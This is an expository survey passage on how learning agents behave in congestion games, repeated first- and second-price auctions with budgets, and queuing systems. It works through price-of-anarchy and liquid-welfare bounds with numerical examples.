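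When players improve one at a time, each move lowers Φ, so play never returns to an earlier outcome. There are only finitely many outcomes, so play must eventually stop. It can stop only where nobody gains by moving alone, which is a pure Nash equilibrium. If players don't take turns, play may never stop. For example, if Ann and Ben start on the same link and always respond at the same time, they will switch back and forth together forever.

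### Two equilibria of very different value

A potential guarantees that this process converges, but the equilibrium can still be very inefficient. Suppose two players each choose action 1 or action 2. They each get 1 if they both choose action 1, K > 1 if they both choose action 2, and nothing if their choices differ. Their common payoff is a potential, which improving moves increase. Both matching outcomes are equilibria, because a player who moves alone gets nothing. The price of anarchy over pure equilibria is therefore K, which can be arbitrarily large. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each player chooses action 2 with probability 1/(K + 1) and has an expected payoff of K/(K + 1), so including mixed equilibria raises the price of anarchy to K + 1.

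However, only a small share of starting points may lead to the worse equilibrium. Under replicator dynamics, a continuous-time version of exponential weights, a player shifts towards action 2 whenever the other player chooses it with probability above 1/(K + 1). Piliouras and colleagues use an earlier geometric argument to show that at least K/(K + 1) of starting points lead to the better equilibrium. For K = 10 that is 91%, so the average payoff over random starting points is at least 9.18 out of a possible 10. For K = 2, their exact calculation implies that about 74% of starting points lead to the better equilibrium.

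They also show that averaging over starting points does not give a generally valid bound. In their version of the game, players pay 1 at the better equilibrium and K at the worse one, and the average cost is always less than twice the optimum. But the ratio of average cost to optimum, like the price of anarchy, changes when the same constant is added to every cost. With K = 2, subtracting 0.99 from every cost raises the ratio from 1.26 to about 27.

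### When the potential tracks the cost

In congestion games, the potential is close to the social cost. With affine delays, a resource with load x contributes ax² + bx to the cost and ax(x + 1)/2 + bx to the potential, so Φ ≤ C ≤ 2Φ. Let s̄ be the outcome with the lowest potential. It is an equilibrium, because nobody can lower Φ by moving, and

C(s̄) ≤ 2Φ(s̄) ≤ 2Φ(s*) ≤ 2C(s*).

The price of stability is the cost of the best equilibrium divided by the optimal cost, so with affine delays it is at most 2. This bound may not be tight. For polynomial delays of degree d with non-negative coefficients, Roughgarden notes that C ≤ (d + 1)Φ, so the price of stability is at most d + 1 by the same argument. The price of anarchy in these games grows exponentially in d, so it matters more which equilibrium the learners reach as d increases.

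Ordinary best-response play can stop at any equilibrium, including a poor one. Adding noise can help. Suppose a randomly chosen player moves at each step and picks each action with probability proportional to exp(−βc), where c is the action's current cost. In the long run, the fraction of time spent in each outcome is proportional to exp(−βΦ), so for large β the players are almost always at an outcome with the lowest potential. In the game with payoffs 1 and K, if K = 2 and β = 5, the players spend about 148 times as long at the better equilibrium as at the worse one. But if they start at the worse one, they take about 300 moves on average to reach the better one, and this time grows roughly like exp(β).

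Penna (2015), in *The price of anarchy and stability in general noisy best-response dynamics*, found that earlier results on the benefits of noise can depend strongly on the schedule of moves. Under other natural schedules, a small amount of noise is not enough by itself to improve the equilibria that players reach.

### Bounds that hold before play settles

Even with affine delays, best-response play can take exponentially many moves to reach an equilibrium. Roughgarden shows that the cost of play comes close to the smoothness bound much sooner if the player with the most to gain always moves next.

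Let Δ(s) be the sum of what the k players would each save by switching alone from s to their part of the optimum. The smoothness proof gives

C(s) ≤ λ/(1 − μ) · C(s*) + Δ(s)/(1 − μ).

Call s bad if Δ(s) is at least ε(1 − μ)·C(s). In every other outcome, the cost is at most λ/((1 − μ)(1 − ε)) times the optimum. In a bad outcome, at least one player can save ε(1 − μ)·C(s)/k or more. The next move therefore lowers the potential by at least that amount and, since Φ ≤ C, by at least a fraction ε(1 − μ)/k of its current value. The potential never rises and can't fall below its minimum Φmin, so the number of bad outcomes is at most about

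k/(ε(1 − μ)) · ln(Φ(s⁰)/Φmin),

where s⁰ is the starting outcome.

For 100 drivers with affine delays, ε = 0.1 and a starting potential 100 times the minimum, this comes to about 6,900 bad outcomes. In every other outcome, the cost is at most 2.78 times the optimum. A bad outcome can follow a good one, because a move that helps one driver can raise the total cost. But since C ≤ 2Φ, the cost after the first good outcome never exceeds 5.56 times the optimum.

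A similar result holds with high probability if a random player moves each time. If the order is arbitrary, it can take exponentially many moves to reach an outcome with any useful guarantee. The result also requires a potential. Roughgarden cites Mirrokni and Vetta's example of valid utility games without one, where players taking turns to best-respond visit only outcomes with 1/k of the optimal welfare. No-regret players in the same games get at least half of the optimal welfare in the long run. The two results are compatible because best-responding to the current outcome does not guarantee low regret.

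### What multiplicative updates avoid

*Generalized Mirror Descents in Congestion Games* (2016) points out that best-response and generic no-regret dynamics do not select among equilibria and may converge to the worst one. Particular learning rules can do better. *Multiplicative Updates Outperform Generic No-Regret Learning in Congestion Games* (Kleinberg, Piliouras and Tardos, 2009) studies multiplicative weights, a family of rules that includes exponential weights. After each round, players scale down the probability of each action according to its cost, then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. In almost all congestion games, players who use one of these rules with small enough steps converge to a pure equilibrium.

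No-regret play can be much worse than a pure equilibrium. In the earlier example of n equal jobs on n links, a sequence with no regret could put √n jobs on one link in every round. Every pure equilibrium of that game has one job on each link, which is optimal.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that play in every congestion game converges to the set of weakly stable equilibria. An equilibrium is weakly stable if, whenever one player switches to a single action from their mix, every other player stays indifferent among the actions in their own mix. Every pure equilibrium is weakly stable, and when the delays are drawn at random, pure equilibria are the only weakly stable ones with probability 1.

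Ann and Ben's game shows why learners leave a mixed equilibrium. In the mixed equilibrium, each player chooses either link with probability 1/2, and the expected potential is 2.5. If Ann becomes more likely to choose link A by a small probability t, and Ben more likely to choose link B by the same amount, the expected potential falls to 2.5 − 2t². If both become more likely to choose A by t, it rises to 2.5 + 2t². The equilibrium is therefore a saddle point, and learning that lowers the potential moves away from it as the players come to favour different links.

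Piliouras and colleagues prove that mixed equilibria of potential games are generally saddle points. The expected potential is linear in each player's own probabilities, so it curves only when several players change at once. These curvatures sum to zero, so if the potential curves upwards in one joint direction, it must curve downwards in another.

The exact form of the update also matters. *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (2017) compares two versions with a constant step size η. The version that multiplies probabilities by 1 − ηc, where c is the cost, converges for every admissible η, while the version that multiplies them by (1 − η)ᶜ can cycle or become chaotic even with two players and two actions.

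### The equilibria behind the worst-case bound

In July 2026, Piliouras and colleagues made this into a broader criticism of the price of anarchy. They argue that its worst cases are often outcomes that natural learners avoid, and that learners with provably low regret can still behave irrationally or erratically.

Their first point concerns the examples that make the 5/2 bound tight. In the three-driver game, the cost and the potential depend only on how many drivers take their short route:

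| Drivers on the short route | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 15 | 16 | 13 | 6 |
| Potential | 12 | 12 | 10 | 6 |
| Saving for the next driver to switch | 0 | 2 | 4 | |

The bad equilibrium has the highest potential of any outcome. A driver who switches from the long route to the short one saves 2 for each other driver on a short route, so the driver is indifferent only if both others are certain to take the long one. If each of them takes the short route 1% of the time, switching saves 0.04 on average. Drivers who use exponential weights and start with some probability on both routes therefore all move to the short routes and reach the optimum.

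Piliouras and colleagues prove that the same happens in this game under any continuous learning rule that lowers the potential whenever play is out of equilibrium. In the other standard example, a network with four players, the bad equilibrium is a saddle. In their simulations, play that starts near it slows down before turning towards the optimum. They expect similar instability in tight examples with other delay functions, but their proof covers only the standard ones.

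The 5/2 bound still holds, and drivers who never leave the long routes still reach it. The instability also depends on drivers being exactly indifferent between their two routes. Suppose each driver's short route includes a private link with a constant delay of 0.1. All drivers taking their long routes is now a strict equilibrium, so play that starts close enough to it stays there, and the price of anarchy over pure equilibria is 15/6.3 ≈ 2.38. But a driver prefers the long route only if the expected number of other drivers on short routes is below 0.05. Raising the extra delay to 1 makes this equilibrium easier to reach, because the threshold rises to 0.5, but it also lowers the price of anarchy to 15/9 ≈ 1.67.

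### No regret with dominated actions

An action is strictly dominated if another action is better whatever the other players do. Piliouras and colleagues prove that players can have no regret while playing strictly dominated actions in every round, even in congestion games with linear delays and in valid utility games.

Ann and Ben's links show how this is possible. Suppose each player can take a pointless detour on either link, which adds 0.4 to the delay. If Ann and Ben use different links, swap after every round, and always take the detour, each has a delay of 1.4 per round. A player who had instead stayed on one link without the detour would have had a delay of 1 in half the rounds and 2 in the other half, for an average of 1.5. Both players therefore have negative regret, even though taking the detour is a mistake in every round.

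Their total delay is 1.4 times the optimum, which the welfare bound allows. The theorem relies on algorithms chosen to produce such patterns, and common algorithms behave differently. Under exponential weights, the ratio of the probability of choosing a link with the detour to that of choosing the same link without it shrinks by a constant factor every round. Players with no swap regret must also stop taking the detour, because replacing "A with the detour" by "A" would save 0.4 each time.

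Piliouras and colleagues show that play need not converge even when players have no swap regret. They construct a six-player game, with two actions per player, in which swap regret vanishes at a rate of 1/T while the strategies move chaotically. The chaos requires symmetric starting points. In their simulations, small asymmetries led to various cycles instead.

Play can also have a good ratio even though no sensible player would accept it. If 100 drivers all choose the same one of two identical links with delay equal to load, their total delay is only twice the optimum, which is within the 5/2 bound. Yet each driver has a delay of 100 and could have guaranteed an expected delay of at most 50.5 by choosing a link at random. The no-regret condition implies this guarantee, so drivers without regret would not stay there, and the bound on total delay is weaker than the condition it is derived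 from.

### When drivers react too strongly

The third point is about how strongly drivers must react before non-atomic traffic starts to swing between two identical roads with delay xᵖ, as in the earlier example. Take one unit of traffic, and let x be the share on the first road. The drivers use multiplicative weights with step size a, so the next day's share x′ satisfies

ln(x′/(1 − x′)) = ln(x/(1 − x)) − a·[xᵖ − (1 − x)ᵖ].

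An even split is both the equilibrium and the optimum. A small deviation from it is 1 − ap/2ᵖ times as large the next day, with a minus sign meaning that traffic has overshot to the other side. Deviations therefore die out if a < 2ᵖ⁺¹/p. If a is larger, Piliouras and colleagues prove that traffic settles into a two-day cycle between a share σ and a share 1 − σ. The ratio of average cost to the optimum is then

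2ᵖ·[σᵖ⁺¹ + (1 − σ)ᵖ⁺¹],

which approaches 2ᵖ as the step size grows. The worst ratio for a non-atomic equilibrium grows only like p/ln p.

The change can be abrupt. For p = 4, the threshold is a = 8. At a = 9, the formula already gives a cycle with 98.6% of the traffic on one road each day, and the average cost is 14.9 times the optimum, close to the limit of 16. This cycle is regular, but on two roads with different delays, Piliouras and colleagues find Li–Yorke chaos under gradient descent, meaning that there are infinitely many periodic paths and a large set of paths that repeatedly approach each other and separate again.

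Smaller steps restore convergence because the potential of non-atomic traffic is convex. On any day, the gap between the current potential and its minimum is at most the total delay the drivers would have saved by following the equilibrium flow at that day's delays. Averaged over time, this saving can't exceed their regret, so when regret is low, traffic is close to equilibrium on most days. *Learning Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games* (2014) shows that exponential weights with learning rate γₜ on day t has vanishing regret, with each day weighted by its rate, when Σγₜ²/Σγₜ goes to zero. Rates proportional to 1/√t satisfy this condition.

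Piliouras and colleagues reply that the necessary steps may be unrealistically small. At equilibrium each road has a delay of 1/2ᵖ, so if drivers measure delays relative to what they normally experience, the threshold for the step size is only 2/p. Steeper delays therefore require smaller steps, and drivers would need to know how steep the delays are to choose them. Step sizes that shrink like 1/√t get below the threshold without this knowledge, but on a network with m paths, reaching a small relative error takes on the order of m²ᵖ days. For ten paths and p = 4, that is 100 million days. This is a serious objection to using long-run bounds to predict traffic, but not to the bounds themselves, which assume low regret.

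### Best response on random problems

Worst cases may also be rare. Wesley and Brown (2026), in *Toward Understanding the Value of Anarchy*, simulated best-response play on 18,000 random problems with two to six agents and two to nine resources. Each agent picks one resource, and welfare is the total value of the resources picked by at least one agent. An agent's payoff is the welfare that would be lost without it. The welfare without an agent does not depend on that agent's choice, so welfare is itself a potential, and the price of anarchy is at most 2.

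Wesley and Brown had the agents take turns playing best responses until none could gain by changing its action, and tried every order of play. The final welfare averaged 98.5% of the optimum, equivalent to a price of anarchy of about 1.02. The worst equilibrium in any of the problems had 51.5% of the optimal welfare, a price of anarchy of 1.94.

The result mostly reflects how good the equilibria were, since picking an equilibrium at random would have given 98.1%. In the 9,647 problems whose equilibria differed in welfare, best response averaged 97.2% and random selection averaged 96.5%. This advantage is statistically clear but small. The problems were also small, and their values and available actions were drawn uniformly at random.

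Wesley and Brown also stopped some agents from seeing others and had them act as if the unseen agents did nothing. Some problems then had no equilibrium. In about 4% of the roughly 270,000 problems in this larger set, the worst result was half the optimum or less.

### Rules designed to find the best equilibrium

Players who can communicate can aim for the best equilibrium directly. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks* (Kiremitci and Sayin, 2026) studies players who see only their own payoffs and exchange short messages. In each exploration phase, every player picks a random action and plays it most of the time, occasionally trying others to check whether the chosen action is close to a best response. If it is, the player signals "content" with a probability that increases with their payoff; otherwise, they signal "discontent".

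The probabilities are chosen so that, at an equilibrium s, all players signal "content" together with probability ξ^(M − W(s)), where ξ is between 0 and 1 and M is an upper bound on the welfare W. After exploring, each player commits to the action that most often led all players to signal "content". In the game with payoffs 1 and K, let K = 2, M = 4 and ξ = 0.1. All players then signal "content" every time they try the better equilibrium, but only 1% of the time when they try the worse one.

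Kiremitci and Sayin prove that the total welfare shortfall relative to the best equilibrium grows only logarithmically with time, apart from a term due to the experiments within each phase. Their version works when messages travel only between neighbours and links sometimes fail. However, the players must first try a good equilibrium by chance in order to find it. Ten players with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions, and each additional player doubles that number. The players must also signal honestly, since one player can block an equilibrium by always reporting discontent.

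## Repeated auctions: private values, then budgets that run down

The bounds for routing and potential games assume that players repeat one unchanging game. In online advertising, bidders constantly face new items, values and rivals, and they can run out of money. The smoothness argument still works well when values and rivals change. Budgets are harder to handle because they make each round depend on earlier rounds.

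### A bid that ignores the rivals

In a first-price auction for one item, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. If bidder i values the item at vᵢ and wins with a bid of bᵢ, their payoff is vᵢ − bᵢ. Losers have a payoff of zero. Welfare is the winner's value, which equals the bidders' payoffs plus the seller's revenue.

A bidder who bids their full value cannot gain anything, so bidding less makes sense. Suppose bidder i bids half their value while the others keep their bids, and let p be the winning bid before this change. Bidder i either wins and keeps vᵢ/2, or loses, which can happen only if p is at least vᵢ/2. In both cases their payoff is nonnegative and at least vᵢ/2 − p. Roughgarden and colleagues use this deviation to prove that the price of anarchy is at most 2.

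A random bid gives a better constant. Let bidder i draw b between 0 and (1 − 1/e)vᵢ with probability density 1/(vᵢ − b). If the highest rival bid is q, and q lies in this range, the expected payoff is

∫ (vᵢ − b) · 1/(vᵢ − b) db = (1 − 1/e)vᵢ − q,

where b runs from q to (1 − 1/e)vᵢ. The density cancels the profit from winning, so all that remains is the length of the interval of winning bids. If q is above the range, the payoff is zero. Since q ≤ p, the payoff is at least (1 − 1/e)vᵢ − p and never negative. Using the first bound for the bidder with the highest value and zero for everyone else gives

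Σᵢ uᵢ(b*ᵢ, b₋ᵢ) ≥ (1 − 1/e)·maxᵢ vᵢ − p.

This is a smoothness inequality with constants (1 − 1/e, 1), except that the last term is the seller's revenue instead of the current welfare.

Bidders without regret earn, on average, at least as much as this random bid would have earned. Adding the revenue p to both sides turns payoffs into welfare and cancels the −p. Average welfare is therefore at least 1 − 1/e of the optimum in the long run, so the price of anarchy is at most e/(e − 1) ≈ 1.58. The same bound holds when a seller runs many first-price auctions at once and the bidders' values are submodular, meaning that the more items a bidder has, the less an extra one is worth to them.

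The bound is tight even for one item. Suppose Ann values the item at 1 and Ben values it at 0, and in every round both bid the same random amount. With probability 1/e the amount is 0 and Ben gets the item for free. Otherwise the amount is positive and Ann wins the tie. The amount is at most b with probability 1/(e(1 − b)), for b up to 1 − 1/e. If Ann always bid b instead, she would win with that probability and keep 1 − b, so she would average 1/e for any such b. She has no regret because she already averages 1/e, winning with probability 1 − 1/e and paying 1 − 2/e on average. Ben has no regret either, because he values the item at 0 and never pays. But Ann gets the item in only 63% of rounds.

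The example depends on Ben bidding far above his value, which costs him nothing because he loses every tie at a positive price. In a pure Nash equilibrium, the item goes to a bidder with the highest value, since that bidder could otherwise profitably outbid the winner. So in a single auction, unlike in affine routing, the worst case for learners is worse than the worst pure equilibrium.

### Values and bidders that change

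The random bid above depends only on the bidder's own value, so the inequality still holds if everyone's value changes, even if nobody knows the others' values.

Hartline, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *No-Regret Learning in Bayesian Games*, use this idea to prove a general theorem. In every round, each player draws a new private value from their own distribution, independently of the others. If the mechanism satisfies a smoothness inequality with constants (λ, μ), where μ multiplies revenue, the price of anarchy for no-regret players is at most max{1, μ}/λ, the same bound as with fixed values. The benchmark is demanding because the optimum gives each item to whoever values it most in that round.

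In some auctions, the right deviation depends on the rivals' values, for example when they determine which of several items a bidder should bid on. In the proof, the bidder then draws imaginary values for the rivals and deviates as if these were real. Learners don't have to do this, since low regret against every fixed action implies low regret against any random mixture of those actions.

Learners must have no regret separately for each value they might have. Comparing all rounds with one fixed bid is not enough, because a bid of 0.5 may be sensible for an item worth 0.9 but not for one worth 0.3. Players only have to observe their own payoffs and need no information about the others' distributions, but learning can be slow. With 100 possible bids, exponential weights guarantees a regret of at most about 0.04 per round after 10,000 rounds. If the bidder has 100 equally likely values and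 learns about each one separately, each value comes up only about 100 times, and the guarantee weakens to 0.43, which is almost useless when values lie between 0 and 1.

*Smoothness Meets Autobidding* (Colini-Baldeschi, Klumper and colleagues, 2025) cites Yaonan Jin and Pinyan Lu's result that the exact price of anarchy for equilibria with one item and independent private values is e²/(e² − 1) ≈ 1.16. The guarantee for learners is thus noticeably weaker than the one for equilibria here too.

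Bidders may also come and go. Suppose Ann wants one of two items and values A at 10 and B at 9. While she is the only bidder, the best allocation gives her A. If Ben arrives, who values A at 10 and B at 0, Ann should get B. When he leaves, she should get A again. Because the best allocation changes as bidders come and go, low regret against each fixed choice guarantees little, as with a road closure.

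Thodoris Lykouris, Vasilis Syrgkanis and Éva Tardos studied this kind of turnover in 2016. Their learners need low adaptive regret, meaning low regret over every interval of consecutive rounds, not just over the whole period. If a player's target changes K times in T rounds, the regrets from the separate intervals add up to order √(KT). With 100 changes in 10,000 rounds, the error per round is about ten times as large as with a fixed target.

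In a large market, someone arrives or leaves in almost every round, and one arrival could change what many others receive in the best allocation. Lykouris et al. therefore compare play with a nearly optimal allocation that changes more slowly. This gives a somewhat weaker constant, but the guarantee holds even with frequent turnover.

### Why budgets rule out no regret

Because spending carries over, the value of winning today depends on which items come later and how much they will cost.

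This makes it impossible to guarantee no regret if the values can be arbitrary. Suppose a rival bids 0.5 in each of T rounds and loses ties. A bidder has a budget of 0.25T, enough to win half the rounds. The item is worth 0.75 to the bidder in the first half. In the second half it is worth either 1 or nothing, and the bidder cannot know which in advance.

If the bidder spends a share x of the budget in the first half, they gain 0.125xT there. If the later items are worth 1, the remaining money earns another 0.25(1 − x)T, but saving the whole budget would have earned 0.25T. If the later items are worthless, spending the whole budget early would have earned 0.125T. With x = 2/3, the bidder gets two-thirds of the best possible payoff in both cases, and any other x does worse in one of them. The shortfall grows in proportion to T, so the average regret does not vanish.

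Fikioris and Tardos (2022), in *Liquid Welfare Guarantees for No-Regret Learning in Sequential Budgeted Auctions*, replace no regret with a competitive ratio. Their benchmark is a bidder who shades every value by the same multiplier m between 0 and 1. This benchmark bidder bids m times the value in each round, or whatever money is left if that is less. Let Ûᵢ(m) be the resulting payoff against the bids that the others actually made. Player i has competitive ratio γ ≥ 1 if

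Uᵢ ≥ (maxₘ Ûᵢ(m) − Reg)/γ,

where Uᵢ is the player's actual payoff and Reg is small compared with T. For γ = 1 this is again no regret. The benchmark takes account of how the bidder's own spending carries over, but not of how rivals would have reacted.

In the example, a bidder using a multiplier of 2/3 wins the early items, and one using 1/2 wins only the later ones. Both optimal plans therefore shade bids by a fixed factor, and no bidder can guarantee a ratio below 1.5.

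Fikioris and Tardos also give an algorithm that achieves γ = T/B with high probability, where B is the budget and no item is worth more than 1. A budget of T/4, for example, gives γ = 4. The algorithm treats each multiplier on a fine grid as an action with a reward and a cost, and applies a known method for learning with a limited resource. When budgets are proportional to T, no algorithm can guarantee a better ratio in general.

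### Liquid welfare, and a proof in two cases

Ordinary welfare is a poor benchmark for bidders with budgets. A bidder who values every item highly but has almost no money can't be expected to win very often. Liquid welfare therefore counts each bidder's value only up to their budget:

LW = Σᵢ min{Bᵢ, Vᵢ},

where Vᵢ is the total value of the items that bidder i wins. Someone with a budget of 100 who wins items worth 1,000 contributes 100.

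Fikioris and Tardos bound this quantity for first-price auctions without assuming anything about how values vary. Let LWᵢ* be bidder i's contribution to the optimal liquid welfare, let Oᵢ be the set of rounds they would win in the optimal allocation, and let pₜ be the winning bid in round t. In the proof, they consider what bidder i would have earned with some fixed multiplier θ.

If this multiplier would have exhausted the budget, the bidder would have spent almost all of Bᵢ on items worth at least 1/θ times their price. The payoff would then have been at least

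(1/θ − 1)·Bᵢ ≥ (1 − θ)/θ · LWᵢ*,

up to a constant that does not grow with T.

If the multiplier θ would not have exhausted the budget, no smaller multiplier would have done so either, because it wins fewer items and pays less for each. The budget can then be ignored, and the argument for a single auction applies. Draw the multiplier m between 0 and θ with density c/(1 − m), where c = 1/ln(1/(1 − θ)). After the same cancellation as before, the expected payoff is at least

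c·(θ·LWᵢ* − Σ pₜ), with the sum over the rounds in Oᵢ.

For θ = 1 − 1/e, c equals 1 and this is the (1 − 1/e, 1) inequality again.

To combine the cases, take γ = 1 and ignore the small regret terms. Let Pᵢ be what bidder i pays in total. For a bidder whose winnings are worth less than their budget, the actual payoff is LWᵢ − Pᵢ, so each bidder satisfies one of these inequalities:

- LWᵢ* ≤ LWᵢ, if their winnings are worth at least their budget.
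- LWᵢ* ≤ θ/(1 − θ) · (LWᵢ − Pᵢ), if θ would have exhausted the budget.
- LWᵢ* ≤ (LWᵢ − Pᵢ)/(cθ) + (1/θ)·Σ pₜ, if it would not.

The sets Oᵢ do not overlap, so the price terms add up to at most 1/θ times the total payments. Apart from a small regret term, nobody pays more than their own liquid welfare. Bidders in the first group therefore count for up to 1 + 1/θ times their liquid welfare, where the 1 covers their own share of the optimum and the 1/θ covers the bidders their payments may have kept from winning. With θ = 1/√2, both 1 + 1/θ and θ/(1 − θ) equal 1 + √2, and the remaining coefficient is smaller, so the price of anarchy is at most 1 + √2, or about 2.41.

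For larger γ the bound is γ + 1/2 + O(1/γ), or about 4.67 at γ = 4. It can't be much lower. Suppose a bidder wins only a fraction 1/γ of identical items and then stops bidding, so the rest go to a rival who hardly values them. The bidder's competitive ratio is about γ, and liquid welfare is below the optimum by about the same factor.

Fikioris and Tardos also show that the price can be 2 when γ = 1. Suppose two bidders each have a budget of 100 for 10,000 rounds, and each item is worth 1 to Ann and 0.01 to Ben. Ann bids 0.01 every time, and Ben bids very slightly less. Ann wins every item and spends her whole budget, so the liquid welfare is 100. If she won only 100 rounds and Ben won the other 9,900, it would be 100 + 99 = 199. Neither bidder has any reason to complain, except that Ann could have bid very slightly less. The items Ann wins are worth 10,000 to her, whereas in the allocation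 that maximizes liquid welfare, the items are worth only 199 to their winners. The example is inefficient only because liquid welfare ignores value beyond the budget.

### Second-price auctions and pacing

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. No bound like the one for first-price auctions holds here. Fikioris and Tardos reproduce a counterexample by Jason Gaitonde and colleagues in which the price of anarchy is unbounded even though no bidder has any regret.

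Ann and Ben both value the item at 1 in each of 1,000 rounds. Ann has a budget of 10 and Ben has a budget of 1,000. Ann always bids 1 and Ben always bids 0, so Ann wins every item for free and cannot do better. Ben has no regret either, because he would have to pay 1 for an item worth 1. Ann's budget limits the liquid welfare to 10, but it would be 1,000 if Ben won every round. The ratio is 100, and it grows without bound as Ann's budget shrinks toward zero.

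In a first-price auction, Ann would run out of money after ten rounds. The proof needs this link between high bids and high payments. It bounds Ben's missed opportunities in terms of the bids that kept him out, which the winners pay in a first-price auction. In the counterexample, those bids add up to 1,000, but the seller's revenue is zero.

Gaitonde and colleagues showed that a factor of 2 holds again, in both first- and second-price auctions, if all bidders use a particular pacing algorithm and their values are drawn independently in every round from the same distribution. Santiago Balseiro and Yonatan Gur designed this algorithm to spread a budget over time. It multiplies each value by a shading factor, which it raises after rounds when the bidder spent less than the average budget per round and lowers after rounds when they spent more. In the counterexample, Ben spends nothing, so he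 would raise his bids. Ann would then have to pay for her items, which would push her spending above her target of 0.01 per round, so she would bid less.

The factor of 2 therefore depends on how the bidders learn, not just on how low their regret is. In second-price auctions where software bids for advertisers, every equilibrium is within a factor of 2 of the optimal liquid welfare. *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* (2026) shows that it is NP-hard to decide whether even a marginally better equilibrium exists, so improving on the factor by choosing among equilibria is also difficult.

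An even simpler pacing rule gives strong protection when every win is worth the same. Fikioris, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Temporal Guarantees in Budgeted Sequential Auctions*, study the update

bₜ₊₁ = bₜ + η(ρ − payment in round t),

where ρ is the bidder's budget per round, measured so that all budgets together come to 1 per round. Adding up the updates shows that the bidder's total spending is ρT + (b₁ − bₜ₌ₑₙ𝒹)/η, where the last bid is the one after round T. If the first bid is at most ρ, the bids never fall below it, so the bidder cannot overspend.

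With η = 1/√T and a first bid of ρ, the bidder wins at least ρT − 3√T rounds however the others bid within their budgets. For example, a bidder with half of the total budget (ρ = 1/2) wins at least 4,700 of 10,000 rounds. If everyone uses the rule in first-price auctions, their wins also become evenly spaced, and bidders with equal budgets end up taking turns. But the guarantee concerns shares of wins, so it does not help get items to the bidders who value them most.

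Fikioris and colleagues note that little else is known about what happens when several budgeted learners bid against one another. Without budgets, having no swap regret limits how far a rival can manipulate a learner, but nobody has found an equivalent condition for bidders with budgets.

### Tighter bounds for other auctions

Kroll, Schäfer and Tsikiridis (2026), in *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets*, obtain exact constants in a slightly different model. They consider coarse correlated equilibria of a single auction, possibly for many items at once, in which each bidder must stay within budget only on average. Deviations must satisfy the same condition.

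For first-price auctions, they multiply the density of the random bid by μ and widen its range to (1 − e^(−1/μ))vᵢ, which gives smoothness constants λ = μ(1 − e^(−1/μ)) and μ. Without budgets, μ = 1 is best. With budgets, bidders who have reached their limit add 1 to one of the terms, as they did in the earlier proof, and the bound becomes

max{1/λ, μ/λ + 1}.

The two terms are equal at μ ≈ 0.543, where the bound is 2.188. This bound is exact, even for bidders who must use one multiplier for all their items.

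The result is lower than 2.41 because a bidder who cannot afford a deviation in every auction can sit out at random often enough to stay within budget. A bidder with a fixed multiplier in a repeated auction instead spends until the budget runs out, and may miss the most valuable rounds. If all rounds are alike, this makes little difference. Repeated independent draws from the worst equilibrium of Kroll and colleagues should then leave bidders with vanishing regret against every multiplier. That seems to raise the lower bound for repeated auctions at γ = 1 from 2 to 2.188, which would leave a gap only between 2.188 and 2.41.

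Kroll and colleagues find that budgets do more harm in some auction formats than in others:

| Format | Price without budgets | Price with budgets |
|---|---|---|
| First-price | 1.582 | 2.188 |
| All-pay (losers pay their bids too) | 2 | 3 |
| Second-price | 2 | 2 |
| Uniform price (identical units, all sold at the highest losing bid) | 2.188 | 2.188 |
| Generalised second-price (ranked advertising slots) | 2.310 | 2.582 |

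The last three rows assume that a bidder's winning bids do not exceed their liquid welfare on average. Ann violates this condition in the second-price counterexample, where her winning bids total 1,000 and her liquid welfare is 10.

The price of anarchy also depends on the bidders' objectives. Many automated bidders maximise the total value they win, subject to a minimum return on what they spend, instead of maximising value minus payment. For simultaneous first-price auctions with such return constraints, Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues prove a bound over all coarse correlated equilibria of 2 if every bidder maximises total value, and 2.18 if some maximise value minus payment instead. But Kroll and colleagues cite an earlier result that, when value maximisers have budgets and must use a single multiplier, the price of anarchy grows in proportion to the number of bidders.

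### Items sold one after another

When a seller auctions items in sequence, bidders can also respond to who won the earlier ones. Paes Leme, Syrgkanis and Tardos studied equilibria of sequential first-price auctions without budgets. The price of anarchy is at most 2 if each bidder wants only one item, but it is unbounded for general submodular values. For learners with submodular values, Fikioris and Tardos prove a finite bound, which is about 2.62 at γ = 1.

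A small example shows how both can be true. A seller auctions two items, one after the other. Ann values each at 9 and wants both. Ben wants only one and values it at 5. If Ann wins the first item, Ben will compete for the second, and she will have to pay 5 for it. If Ben wins the first item, he will drop out, and Ann will get the second for free. Winning the first item therefore costs her 5 more later, so she will bid only 9 − 5 = 4 for it. Ben wins it at 4, and welfare is 5 + 9 = 14 instead of the optimal 18.

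This is an equilibrium, but Ann has regret. Against Ben's bids of 4 and then 0, a multiplier of 0.45 would have won her both items at 4.05 each, for a payoff of 9.9 instead of 9. But Ben would have bid more for the second item if he had lost the first. Ann's equilibrium strategy takes this into account, while her regret is calculated as if his bids were fixed.

A bound for no-regret learners automatically covers Nash equilibria in a one-shot game, but not in a sequential auction. No-regret learners in a sequential auction also need not be at equilibrium, because they might gain by anticipating their rivals' reactions.

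The proof for submodular values must also account for how each item's value depends on what the bidder has already won. It uses one fixed multiplier θ instead of a random one. If the budget does not bind, any item the bidder fails to win with this multiplier would have added at most pₜ/θ to the bidder's value. By submodularity, the items the bidder wins are then worth at least the value of the bidder's items in the optimal allocation minus 1/θ times those items' prices. At γ = 1, the best choice is θ ≈ 0.62.

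The bound still depends on learners having a bounded competitive ratio, and Fikioris and Tardos leave open whether any algorithm can guarantee one for submodular values. Their algorithm treats the reward and cost of each multiplier in a round as independent of the bidder's earlier choices, but with submodular values, a multiplier that wins more items early lowers the value of later ones.

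## Packet queues: unserved work carried to the next round

Undelivered packets in a network carry over to the next round, as spending did in the auctions above, and add to whatever arrives next. Gaitonde and Tardos (2020) were the first to study selfish learners in such a system, in *Stability and Learning in Strategic Queuing Systems*.

The players are queues, which represent routers. In each round, queue i receives a new packet with probability λᵢ. Every queue with packets waiting sends its oldest one to a server of its choice. Each server tries to serve only the oldest packet it receives, and server j succeeds with probability μⱼ. All unserved packets return to their queues. Each queue sees only whether its own packet was served.

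### Stability as a measure of welfare

Gaitonde and Tardos ask whether the system is stable, meaning that the expected number of waiting packets stays below some constant forever. If a backlog keeps growing, so do the delays. Throughput is not a useful measure of welfare here because it is the same in the long run for all outcomes in which no backlog keeps growing. In those outcomes, every queue clears packets as fast as they arrive.

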